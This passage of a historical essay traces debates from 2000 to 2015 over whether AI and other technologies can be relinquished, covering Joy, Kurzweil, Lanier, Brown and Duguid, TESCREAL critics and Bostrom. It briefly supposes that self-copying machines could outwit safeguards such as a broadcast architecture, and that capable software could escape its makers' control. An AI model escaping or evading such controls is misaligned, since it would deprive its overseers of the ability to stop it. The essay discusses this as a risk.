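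### Accepting the forecast but not the conclusion

Until 1999 Joy expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits made from individual molecules had become practical, and he concluded that computers could keep improving at the same pace for another 30 years. By 2030, after 20 doublings of 18 months each, they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot species able to make improved copies of itself was only a small step further. After a career spent struggling to make software reliable, he concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so a future with these robots would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined.

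Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because robots, engineered germs and tiny machines might all copy themselves, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought individuals or small groups could misuse these technologies without large factories or rare materials, because "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

Joy wrote that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He did not believe it was too late to change course, but he thought the last chance was approaching. He used the Manhattan Project to explain why technology seems unstoppable. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but when some physicists wondered whether to stop after Germany surrendered, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, argued for continuing. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum,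 since the first test was almost ready. Momentum was not the only reason, because the war against Japan was still going on. But the case shows that a project begun to beat a rival can continue after that rival is defeated.

Joy thought an arms race over the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such a race is very hard to end. In 2000 he saw people being driven to develop them by habits, desires, the economic system and a competitive need to know, rather than by an enemy like Nazi Germany. He therefore rejected, at least for the time being, the claim that competition leaves people no choice.

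Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. He thought emigrating into space would abandon most people, and those who left might take the problem with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought nothing could prevent it from malfunctioning and attacking the biosphere.

### Biological weapons and the problem of checking

Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up developing biological weapons. In his account, the government realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them. This reverses the "someone else will" argument, because if copying is much easier than inventing, the country that goes first does the hard part for its enemies. The precedent has a serious flaw, however. American restraint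 meant there was one fewer set of designs to copy, but it did not persuade the main rival to stop. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept building them.

Joy thought that checking compliance would be difficult but possible, and that it would be harder where forbidden work resembled permitted work. Nuclear weapons had been comparatively easy to monitor, because inspectors could measure radioactivity and most military research took place in government laboratories. The new technologies were mainly commercial, so inspectors would have to enter companies and monitor computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and suggested new protections for trade secrets to make inspection acceptable. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an oath and report violations, whatever the personal consequences.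 His model was the system for biological weapons, but that system was weak. The 1972 treaty provides for no inspectors, and talks to strengthen it collapsed in 2001.

Joy's reason for alarm also makes his remedy harder to apply. If knowledge alone is enough to cause a disaster, inspectors have very little to look for. This is a serious problem for engineered germs, but it matters less for intelligent robots, because Joy estimated that they would need far more powerful computers, and inspectors could find the factories that make the chips. His proposal therefore suits AI better than it suits genetic engineering, although his essay treats them alike.

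### What Kurzweil's objections prove

Kurzweil often appeared with Joy on panels as the optimist, but he usually ended up defending Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible. When a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years, Kurzweil replied that this was about right at the current rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so a hundred years of progress would take only 25. A steady doubling gives about 30 years, but he also thought the doubling itself was speeding up. Nobody had built such a machine by 2026.

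Kurzweil rejected relinquishing whole fields for several reasons. He asked whether society should tell millions of people with cancer and other diseases that it was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. This objection assumes that relinquishment would work, because a ban that failed to stop the research would not deprive patients of those treatments. He also called relinquishment "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". Like his remark about repealing capitalism, this objection is much weaker if a rule binds every competitor.

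Kurzweil's objection that a ban would prevent cures assumes that it would stop research, while his objection that a ban would push research underground seems to assume that the work would continue, "unimpeded by ethics and regulation". Both objections can hold only if a ban stops the useful work but misses the dangerous work. This is plausible for genetic engineering, because a new medicine needs hospitals, trials and a factory, while a dangerous germ might need only a few skilled people with ordinary equipment. It is much less plausible for AI that needs very large computers.

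Kurzweil warned that after a ban terrorists "would have all the expertise", though they might have less of it than they could have learned from the journals, suppliers and trained staff of a thriving field. The important question is whether a ban weakens defenders more than attackers, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he gave some evidence that it could. Researchers sequenced the SARS virus within 31 days of the outbreak, which helped them quickly develop a test for carriers. Kurzweil exaggerated the improvement by saying that sequencing HIV had taken fifteen years, when scientists had published its sequence by 1985, about two years after isolating the virus. Even so, people trying to contain SARS clearly benefited from biotechnology that a broad ban might have prevented.

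In the same book, Kurzweil wrote that the only conceivable way to stop the acceleration on every front was "a worldwide totalitarian system that relinquishes the very idea of progress". He thought such a system was unlikely because the internet and mobile phones spread power too widely. He also thought it would probably fail because destructive work would continue in secret.

Joy had not proposed stopping progress on every front, but Kurzweil argued that even a limited proposal would lead to total control because technologies are too entangled to separate. He saw nanotechnology as the end result of making everything smaller, which a great many projects pursue for different reasons. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had written that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. Kurzweil condemned Kaczynski's methods and conclusions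 but thought he was right about this. If the entanglement were complete, nobody could give up a dangerous technology without giving up nearly everything, and this is the only one of Kurzweil's objections that comes close to showing that restraint is impossible. It is a good argument against banning nanotechnology as a whole, but it does not rule out banning a particular kind of device.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued more bluntly that relinquishment was impossible. The essay was published by the Extropy Institute, which he had helped found to promote the technological transformation of humanity. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero", since six billion people would never agree to it and governments had failed even to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than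 none because it would disarm responsible people. The nuclear example is weaker than he suggested, since only eight countries had the weapons in 2000, more than half a century after the first test.

More also gave a moral argument that does not depend on relinquishment being impossible. He wrote that people die one by one every day of ageing and disease, and that holding back technologies that might save them is unforgivable. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, he said, it might still be the wrong choice for people who value knowledge and progress above safety. Like Yudkowsky, who had his own reasons for opposing the suppression of nanotechnology, More argued that nobody could stop the technology and also did not want it stopped. That may help explain why he spent so little effort on how a treaty might work.

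### Protesters, regulators and forecasts that failed

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Joy and the optimists were making the same mistake. In April 2000, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) accused forecasters of "tunnel vision" for following a technology's development and leaving out the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that redirect it. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) called the shared assumption technological determinism. Both camps believed they could predict social outcomes by looking at the technology, and disagreed only about whether they would like the results.

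Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light every home and power family cars from a plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but Brown and Duguid counted around 100. They attributed the difference to accidents, protests, regulation, the interests of coal and gas producers, and technical problems that the forecasters had treated as details. The case shows that a technology can be feasible, useful and backed by powerful governments and still fall far short of a confident forecast. Because some of the obstacles were technical or economic, it does not show that public opposition alone can hold a technology back.

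They also pointed to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Consumers then boycotted the products, European governments put up legal obstacles, and the agricultural company Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from it and faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces turned up where they should not have been. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who declared food biotechnology dead. That forecast also failed, and farmers around the world now plant more than four times as large an area of modified crops as in 2000. The protests changed where farmers grew these crops and which ones companies developed, but did not stop the technology.

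In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave similar evidence while complaining about delays to new technologies. He wrote that opposition from Greenpeace and other activists had delayed Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years. He also complained that the US Food and Drug Administration delayed new medical technologies by five to ten years, and that a single death in a gene-therapy trial could severely restrict research. He was still confident that the useful technologies would prevail in the end. Partly because of technical problems with early versions, the Philippines did not approve Golden Rice for commercial planting until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Wise or not, these delays happened in democracies and did not require abolishing progress.

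Brown and Duguid were less fair to Joy when they wrote that he could not see any controls, since he had proposed treaties, inspections and professional codes. Their later essay argued more convincingly that refusals by individual scientists looked feeble beside the catastrophe he described, and that so much gloom might discourage people from acting. They also suggested that warnings can prevent what they predict, as they believed had happened with Thomas Malthus's forecast of mass starvation. But a warning works only if somebody acts on it, and the Malthus example is doubtful because farmers produced more food mainly for ordinary economic reasons.

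Their reassurance about AI looks weaker now. In 2000 they wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's ability to learn, use language or show common sense. The AI systems that have improved most since then did so by learning from data. This undermines their confidence that people had plenty of time to restrain the technology, but not their argument that society can restrain one.

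### Giving up one design at a time

Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable". He supported "fine grained" relinquishment, in which scientists give up particular dangerous designs but keep working in the field. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also favoured a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a machine must get its copying instructions from a secure central server and cannot multiply once the server stops sending them.

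By 2005 they disagreed even less. Joy told Kurzweil by email that he had never intended to give up whole fields. He wanted scientists to voluntarily adopt limits, such as a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology, before a catastrophe led to harsher rules. He had become a venture capitalist and was investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. Kurzweil thought the ban reasonable but wanted two exceptions, one for a protective swarm that might eventually have to copy itself and one for probes that would explore other solar systems.

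Accepting these limits means conceding that people can steer at least the details of development. Kurzweil could reply that a safer design often provides the same benefits, so a company that gives up the dangerous one loses little to its competitors. On this view, people can choose the form a technology takes but cannot refuse the capability itself. This distinction explains why he could support the guideline and still think nanotechnology inevitable.

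Kurzweil's objection that a ban would drive research underground also applies to the narrow rules he supported. A terrorist who would ignore a ban on nanotechnology would also ignore a guideline about self-copying machines, and Kurzweil admitted that a determined opponent could defeat all the proposed safeguards. He supported them anyway, because they would probably prevent accidents. He also praised the biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, and he wrote that scientists had followed the rules strictly for thirty years. So he accepted that a rule can be useful even if some people break it. If that is true of narrow rules, critics of broader ones have to show that the lost benefits would outweigh the extra safety.

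*The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a review of the book in Philosophy Now, doubted even Kurzweil's hope that nations and companies would agree to forgo certain high-risk fields, and said history gave little reason for optimism.

Kurzweil expected tiny medical robots to defeat engineered viruses in the 2020s, and AI to defeat hostile nanomachines after that, but he could not name anything that would reliably protect people from AI. Safeguards like the broadcast architecture work only because the machines are not intelligent enough to get around them. He recommended an open market, in which customers would accept or reject each improvement, and a society that practised the values it wanted machines to have, and he acknowledged that this was vague.

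By Kurzweil's own account, AI was the technology people would be least able to control once they had built it, which is the best reason to give up a technology. He still called it inevitable, because progress would come through hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself", with no obvious place to stop, and this is a serious problem for any regulator. But nanotechnology also advances by small, harmless steps, and there he had been willing to choose a stopping point, at machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

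## Jaron Lanier's critique of "cybernetic totalism", 2000

Joy believed the forecasts of intelligent machines and wanted people to act on them. A few months later Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, attacked the forecasts and the thinking behind them. He argued that faster hardware alone would not make computers intelligent, because people were so bad at writing software. He also argued that anyone who described technology as an independent force was refusing responsibility for it.

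Lanier's essay appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's work. Edge dates it 10 November 2000, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had commented on it by 25 September, and members of the Extropians list were arguing about it a day later. *Wired* ran a version in December. According to Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), its subtitle was "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines".

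### Six beliefs and one date

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs he had met among his friends and colleagues in computing. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Lanier admired it and objected only to people who treated one great metaphor as the whole truth. He listed six beliefs:

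1. Patterns of information provide the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution is the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and in about 2020 computers will overwhelm everything else, after which human life will be impossible or unrecognisable.

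The predicted break in history depends on somebody writing a program clever enough to design its own successors. Lanier saw no evidence that people could write one. Believers therefore hoped that software would evolve by itself, as animals had, and that Moore's law would make the evolution quick. Lanier accepted the hardware trend and expected a cheap computer a million times faster than his own within about 30 years. He disputed the sufficiency step of the argument, the claim that enough computing power leads to superhuman AI.

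Lanier's date of 2020 was not quite fair to Kurzweil. In his reply, *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) explained that 2020 was only his date for affordable hardware. He expected the software about ten years later, and a singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. Lanier's date was closer to the one in Yudkowsky's early essay.

### Why faster computers might not be better ones

Lanier blamed much of the trouble on what he called brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". A single wrong character can stop a program, whereas a slightly warped door usually still closes. As a program grows, more and more of it is old code that other code depends on, and programmers spend their time on small incompatibilities between parts that different people wrote for different purposes. Planning ahead could make the next programmer's job easier, but it is slow and expensive. He thought Moore's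 law made this worse, because companies rushed out new versions to use each new generation of processors.

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. A program that compares every item in a collection with every other item needs about n² steps for n items. If the collection and the computer's speed both double, the program has four times as much work and takes twice as long. Faster hardware helps even less when each extra item doubles the number of steps, because a computer that is twice as fast can then handle only one more item in the same time.

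Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search their contents. In about 1990 it took an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was much better in every respect, but the program had to run overnight. One reason was that hard disk capacity had grown faster than read speed. The time to read a whole disk is its capacity divided by its read speed, so it rises whenever capacity grows faster, even if both improve exponentially.

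He also doubted that a small, fast-changing part of a system could transform the rest. Germs adapt to new drugs quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could write a new Java applet (a small program that runs inside a web page) in an afternoon, but it would look much like other applets, because the browser and the operating system under it changed slowly. He rejected the idea that a neural network running on Linux might grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system, because in every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much.

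If Lanier was right, computers would keep getting faster while software stayed mediocre, and maintaining it would eventually employ almost everybody on "a planet of helpdesks". He called the maddening faults of computers humanity's best insurance for its long-term survival. This reassurance is strange from a critic of determinism, because it relies on the nature of software to protect people, much as Kurzweil relied on the nature of hardware to deliver progress. Neither argument requires anyone to decide anything. On the Extropians list, Molloy (2000) called the essay a possible "soothing tranquilizer" for anyone terrified of the future, and a MetaFilter contributor (2000) who agreed with Lanier thought he had made Joy's warning less frightening.

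### The replies about software

Several people answered that engineers have always built reliable things from unreliable parts. Anders Sandberg (2000), a Swedish computational neuroscientist on the Extropians list, wrote that Lanier's reasoning would apply to all engineering. Engineers use imperfect tools, make mistakes, and add failsafes and backups, so if Lanier were right, every machine should by now be an inoperable pile of backups. George Dyson, a historian of technology, went further in the Reality Club, Edge's discussion forum. McCarty (2000) quoted his reply in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Dyson cited John von Neumann's work on making reliable organisms from unreliable components. He thought it made no difference whether the code or the hardware was bad, and that sloppy code was bringing the digital world to life.

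Von Neumann's method uses many copies of a component and takes a majority vote, which works if the copies fail independently and not too often. But a thousand copies of a faulty program all make the same mistake on the same input, so voting can't correct it. Sandberg's version is better because engineers have other tools besides voting, including tests and separate safety systems. These tools cost money, though, and Lanier claimed that the cost would grow faster than the benefit.

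Kurzweil replied that three or four people in his companies could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. Twelve people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three people working for three months is nine, so the gain is a factor of 16, or four doublings in 25 years. That agrees with his estimate that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. With these figures Kurzweil also conceded a good deal to Lanier, because he thought that the hardware a dollar buys was doubling every year. At those rates, hardware would improve a millionfold over 20 years and programmers about tenfold.

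Kurzweil's figures for speech recognition look much better. In 1985 a program that knew 1,000 words cost $5,000, and in 2001 one that knew 100,000 words cost $50. Words per dollar thus rose by a factor of 10,000 in 16 years, doubling about every 14 months. But much of the gain comes from a lower price and faster machines, and vocabulary size measures quantity rather than quality, so the comparison does not show that the methods improved at anything like that rate. He also said that accuracy had improved and that users no longer had to pause between words. These are improvements in quality, but he gave no numbers for them.

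Dan Fabulich, another member of the Extropians list, agreed with Lanier that faster hardware did not yet improve quality. Fabulich (2000) thought it would do so once human-level AI existed, because faster computers would then provide more or quicker minds to work on better designs. He allowed that improving intelligence might be fundamentally hard, in which case change would be gradual and historians would notice it only afterwards. Fabulich was describing what might happen after somebody builds a human-level program, but Lanier's objection was that nobody knew how to build the first one.

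Kurzweil's most important reply to Lanier was about how to build an artificial brain. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while the connections in an adult brain contain about a million times as much. So the plan for a brain can be fairly simple if the brain organises itself as it interacts with the world. He proposed copying this process with neural networks and other methods that learn from data, whose complexity could grow without the brittleness of hand-written rules.

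### What became of the software argument

Kurzweil was right that learning would get around the problem, but wrong to expect that engineers would do this by working out the methods of several hundred brain regions and rebuilding them in software. The best AI systems of the 2020s came mostly from training large networks, which only loosely resemble the brain, on enormous amounts of text and other data. The program that trains such a network is short compared with what the network learns, and Kurzweil had described roughly the same relation between the genome and the brain.

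In 2000 Lanier mocked researchers for expecting computers to become smart and write their own software. AI systems now write software. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells these models, and the figure measures the amount of code, not its quality. Even so, a company that depends on working software would hardly accept so much code from models that could not program.

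His argument about layers failed for a similar reason. A neural network has a fixed design and a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes this layer of numbers quickly and can greatly change what the system does, so nearly the same design can learn to translate French, write programs or describe photographs. Lanier's slow layers still exist beneath it. For example, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux since 2017, and he had guessed that the nanorobots of the future would run it too.

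The indexing problem did not last long. In 2005 Apple added a search program to its operating system that updates its index whenever a file changes, instead of rereading the whole disk each night. Programmers had found a better method rather than waiting for a faster disk. Lanier had allowed for this when he wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Programmers made such achievements, and the hardware made them useful. But he mistakenly expected the next half-century of software to resemble the last, the kind of extrapolation he criticised in others.

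Ordinary software remains as brittle as Lanier said. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopped flights and hospital appointments, and left technicians to repair many machines by hand. He also complained, rightly, that many AI researchers hoped useful software would evolve and had almost stopped caring how it worked. This problem has since become more serious. Engineers who train large networks today can describe the training exactly but can explain only parts of what the finished network does.

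Lanier's forecast about biology has done better than his forecast about AI. He expected bad software to keep advanced medicine expensive, so that the rich might buy near-immortality and become almost a separate species. Kurzweil answered that exponential progress soon makes such technologies almost free. DNA sequencing did become very cheap. But the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, approved by US regulators in 2023 for sickle-cell disease, had a list price of $2.2 million per patient. Most of that price is due to manufacturing, trials and the small number of patients, and little of it to software, so it supports Lanier's prediction of expensive medicine more than his explanation that bad software would be the cause.

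### Choosing the points on a curve

Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta that autumn, and Lanier wrote a postscript about Kurzweil (2000). Lanier had claimed in his response to the Reality Club that fundamental intellectual achievement was not inexorably speeding up, and he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through the Apollo programme and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and predict the end of space exploration. Lanier did not believe this forecast, but he thought Kurzweil used the same method.

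Lanier applied the same method of plotting milestones to moral progress as it looked in his childhood. The American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights came at shorter and shorter intervals, and a graph of them would have pointed to a moral singularity in about 1969. All these changes were real, but the curve came from the choice of milestones. The example is a strong objection to the slide in which Kurzweil ran a single curve from the Cambrian explosion to modern inventions, but a weaker one to the chart of computing power per dollar, where every point measures the same thing. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his charts made the trends clearer.

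Lanier thought exponential growth in nature was usually local and temporary. Dinosaurs had grown larger in a kind of arms race, and a dinosaur who extrapolated might have expected its descendants to touch the moon. Kurzweil objected that a larger body is not always an advantage, whereas cheaper computing always is. This is a good argument that demand for computing will continue, but growth can also stop because the next improvement costs too much. Lanier's postscript cited cars and motorways as a technology too entrenched to improve. Kurzweil said transport had stopped advancing because phone calls and video meetings increasingly met the need for it. Remote communication did not reduce the need much, since airlines carried more than twice as many passengers in 2019 as in 2000, at about the same speed.

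In the postscript, Lanier discusses a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would let Americans live without working, on a comfortable middle-class payment mailed to them every month. Productivity did keep growing exponentially, as the forecast assumed, but that growth did not determine who would receive the gains, and the leisure never came. Lanier suggested several reasons, including public rejection of nuclear power, unequal wealth, and laws and habits that kept people working.

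### Predestination and responsibility

Lanier agreed that technology would bring huge and sudden changes, but he believed that whatever happened would be the responsibility of "individual people who do specific things". He wrote that "treating technology as if it were autonomous is the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". He accused the totalists of sharing a doctrine of historical predestination with some of the worst ideologies. He said the greatest crime of Marxism was its claim to be the only complete way to understand life. He feared that the new ideology could do more harm, because its believers were writing the software on which everyone else would depend.

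Lanier's example of how the prophecy could fulfill itself was the credit rating. Americans borrowed money they did not need so that a simple program would rate them as reliable. In his view, they were making themselves stupid to make the program seem smart. He applied this to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. A computer might pass because it had become more like a person, or because the judge had become less like one. The mechanism is plausible, because people who trust a system's judgment over their own stop checking it, and eventually its output becomes the decision. The chip industry's belief in Moore's law had worked in a comparable way, although there the believers were working to make the prophecy true.

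Daniel Dennett, a philosopher Lanier had named as an intellectual source of the totalists, asked in the reply McCarty quoted whether the totalists were hopelessly wrong or dangerous because they might succeed. He thought the best reading combined the two: they are wrong about their dream, but people who take them seriously will build something else that is evil. This is a fair statement of the prophecy. Elsewhere, according to Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), Dennett told Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism". He also warned that Lanier would attract admirers who knew nothing about computers, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had after criticising AI in 1976.

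The essayist Harvey Blume complained in The American Prospect that reviewers argued with Lanier about practical matters and ignored his warning against totalism. Sandberg, a partial exception, admitted that there was a lot of badly thought-out "fluff" about the coming technological transformation, some of it his own, and thought that combining powerful technology with a belief in manifest destiny could be dangerous. He wanted his fellow transhumanists to improve their thinking and write a good rebuttal.

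In his rebuttal, Kurzweil denied holding that "any particular story is inevitable". He claimed only that evolution, in which he included technology, would continue at its exponential pace. He expected Lanier to agree that human destiny is in our hands, but he counted technology as part of "our hands". That makes the agreement almost meaningless, because it blurs the distinction between machines and the people who choose to use them. We need that distinction to decide, for example, who should answer for it when a machine refuses someone a loan.

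Lanier's argument about responsibility holds even though his argument about software failed, as two plane crashes show. In October 2018 and March 2019, Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control program, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed their noses down. The program acted without a command from the pilots, but investigators still examined Boeing's decisions to rely on one sensor and to leave the program out of the pilots' manuals, and they criticised the officials who had certified the aircraft. They could do this without an opinion on how clever software can become.

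Another of his conclusions is harder to defend. He wrote that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", and that people would stay in control even of advanced nanorobots, for better or worse, because the robots would run old software, evolve too slowly to matter, or depend on humans. But a machine that could write good software and copy itself might escape its makers' control. They would still be responsible for having built it, as someone who starts a forest fire is responsible for the fire, but they might be unable to stop the machine.

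Lanier also says little about competition. If a dozen firms are racing, each engineer is responsible for their own work but can still truthfully say that resigning would change very little. Lanier's essay does not propose an agreement between firms or governments. It does take away one of their excuses, because when a company says "the technology" requires a decision, its own managers made that choice.

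### From cybernetic totalism to TESCREAL

Lanier kept returning to this theme. In *Digital Maoism* (2006) he attacked the idea that an online crowd has a wisdom of its own that matters more than the people in it. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) he developed his point about old code into a theory of "lock-in", in which a quick early design decision becomes a rule that millions of people must live by. *AI Is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), which he wrote with the economist Glen Weyl, repeated almost word for word his claim from 2000 that AI is better understood as a belief system than as a technology.

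Lanier kept his moral argument in *There Is No A.I.* (2023), a *New Yorker* essay about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He described these models as a new form of collaboration among the people whose writing and pictures they learn from, and he wanted developers to trace important results back to those people, who might then be paid. By this time he worked for Microsoft, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. His proposal makes the claim that people are behind the machine more concrete, but tracing an answer to particular sources among trillions of words is difficult, and nobody has done it reliably at that scale.

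The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher version of the critique in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap in their members and ideas, and include many of the people Lanier had in mind. Gebru and Torres argued that these ideologies are why so many researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, as an obvious goal. They traced the ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

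They also made an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose, but nobody can list the conditions under which a system meant to do everything should work, so nobody can properly test its safety. They advised researchers to build systems for specific tasks. Lanier had complained that belief in AI produces bad software, and their argument is a better reason for a similar complaint. It overstates the case, because societies license doctors and drivers after testing only a sample of what they might do. But a doctor's failures are familiar and affect one patient at a time, while a system that serves hundreds of millions of people may fail in unfamiliar ways and affect many of them at once.

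The history has attracted most of the criticism. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, responding in 2023 to earlier uses of the acronym, compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored left-wing futurists. Ozy Brennan argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that it groups together people who disagree about a great deal. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt advanced AI, and investors who want to build it as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres can reply that both camps regard AGI as the most important event in history, and that they set out to explain this shared belief.

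Whether the ideologies caused the pursuit of AGI is harder to establish. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, stated that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, some three decades before anyone called himself an extropian. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also aims to build AGI. Scientific ambition and the hope of profit would probably have led some companies to pursue AGI without Kurzweil or the Extropians list. The movements may still have affected how early the pursuit began, who funded it, and why the founders of several laboratories thought they were entitled to try.

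## Narrower versions of the inevitability claim, 2002–2015

Lanier had attacked the idea that technology moves by itself, but he said little about the competition that Vinge's argument relied on. Between 2002 and 2015, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Dafoe broke the claim that nobody can stop a technology into parts that can be examined separately. Bostrom distinguished what people will eventually be able to do from when they will be able to do it. Yudkowsky asked how many people have to cooperate before a policy works. Dafoe explained when and how competition pushes societies to adopt a technology.

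### Bostrom on the order of arrival

Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is "probably impossible". He then narrowed the claim to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. In those conditions, he thought it would be exceedingly difficult to make a ban "100% watertight". The largest AI systems depend on large chip factories, so they fall outside the conditions in which he was most confident.

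He also asked whether a ban has to stop every violator to be useful. A few violators do little harm if the banned product is a chemical that damages the ozone layer. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China secretly made one of these gases, and the ozone layer kept recovering. But a single violation could be fatal if the product is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. The usefulness of a ban therefore depends on how much damage one violator can do, as well as how many there are.

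Because permanently preventing dangerous technologies looked so hard, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing them down and speeding up beneficial technologies, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Researchers would work on vaccines and sensors while governments delayed biological weapons for as long as possible. He wanted defences against hostile nanomachines to be ready before many countries could build the machines. This policy can succeed even if all the dangerous technologies eventually arrive.

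Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He thought we would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that an early superintelligence would help with other risks, while early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had put AI first for much the same reason.

Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had just built a working assembler and that designs for destructive self-copying machines were already on the internet. He argued that responsible nations should then regulate assemblers, monitor everyone closely and put pressure on any country that refused to cooperate, using force if persuasion failed. Unlike the usual "someone else will" argument, his did not conclude that responsible nations should race the others to build the weapon. He thought a strong enough coalition could hold back a technology, at least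 until defences were ready, though this might lead to war.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom left commercial potential out of the next version of his argument. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* extends this to every capability that the laws of physics allow.

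His reason is that research can reach most capabilities by more than one route. If nobody funds the direct route, people may reach the same capability indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He said the conjecture could be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people were able to develop it but never did, although research in general continued. A lasting agreement not to build superhuman AI would be an example of the second case, so the conjecture assumes that such agreements fail and is little evidence that they do.

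The conjecture is that somebody will eventually obtain each important capability, without any claim about who or when. It would hold whether vaccines came before or after engineered germs. Bostrom allowed that the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all. He added that people might obtain a capability and never use it, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and on chance.

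Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody builds a certain machine. The chance that it exists after 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and after a century it is 87 per cent. If the yearly chance never falls, somebody will almost certainly build the machine eventually, as the conjecture predicts. But if restraint grows stronger and the yearly chance falls steadily, halving every decade, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 26 per cent. Bostrom expected the yearly chance to rise, because everything around the technology keeps improving. The dispute is therefore about whether restraint can strengthen faster than the machine gets easier to build.

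His definition of technology also supports the other side. He counted any useful information that people can pass on, including double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. By that definition, reliable ways to detect a secret AI project or enforce a treaty are technologies too. If the conjecture is true and these technologies are possible, people will eventually develop them, and it matters a great deal whether they do so before superhuman AI exists.

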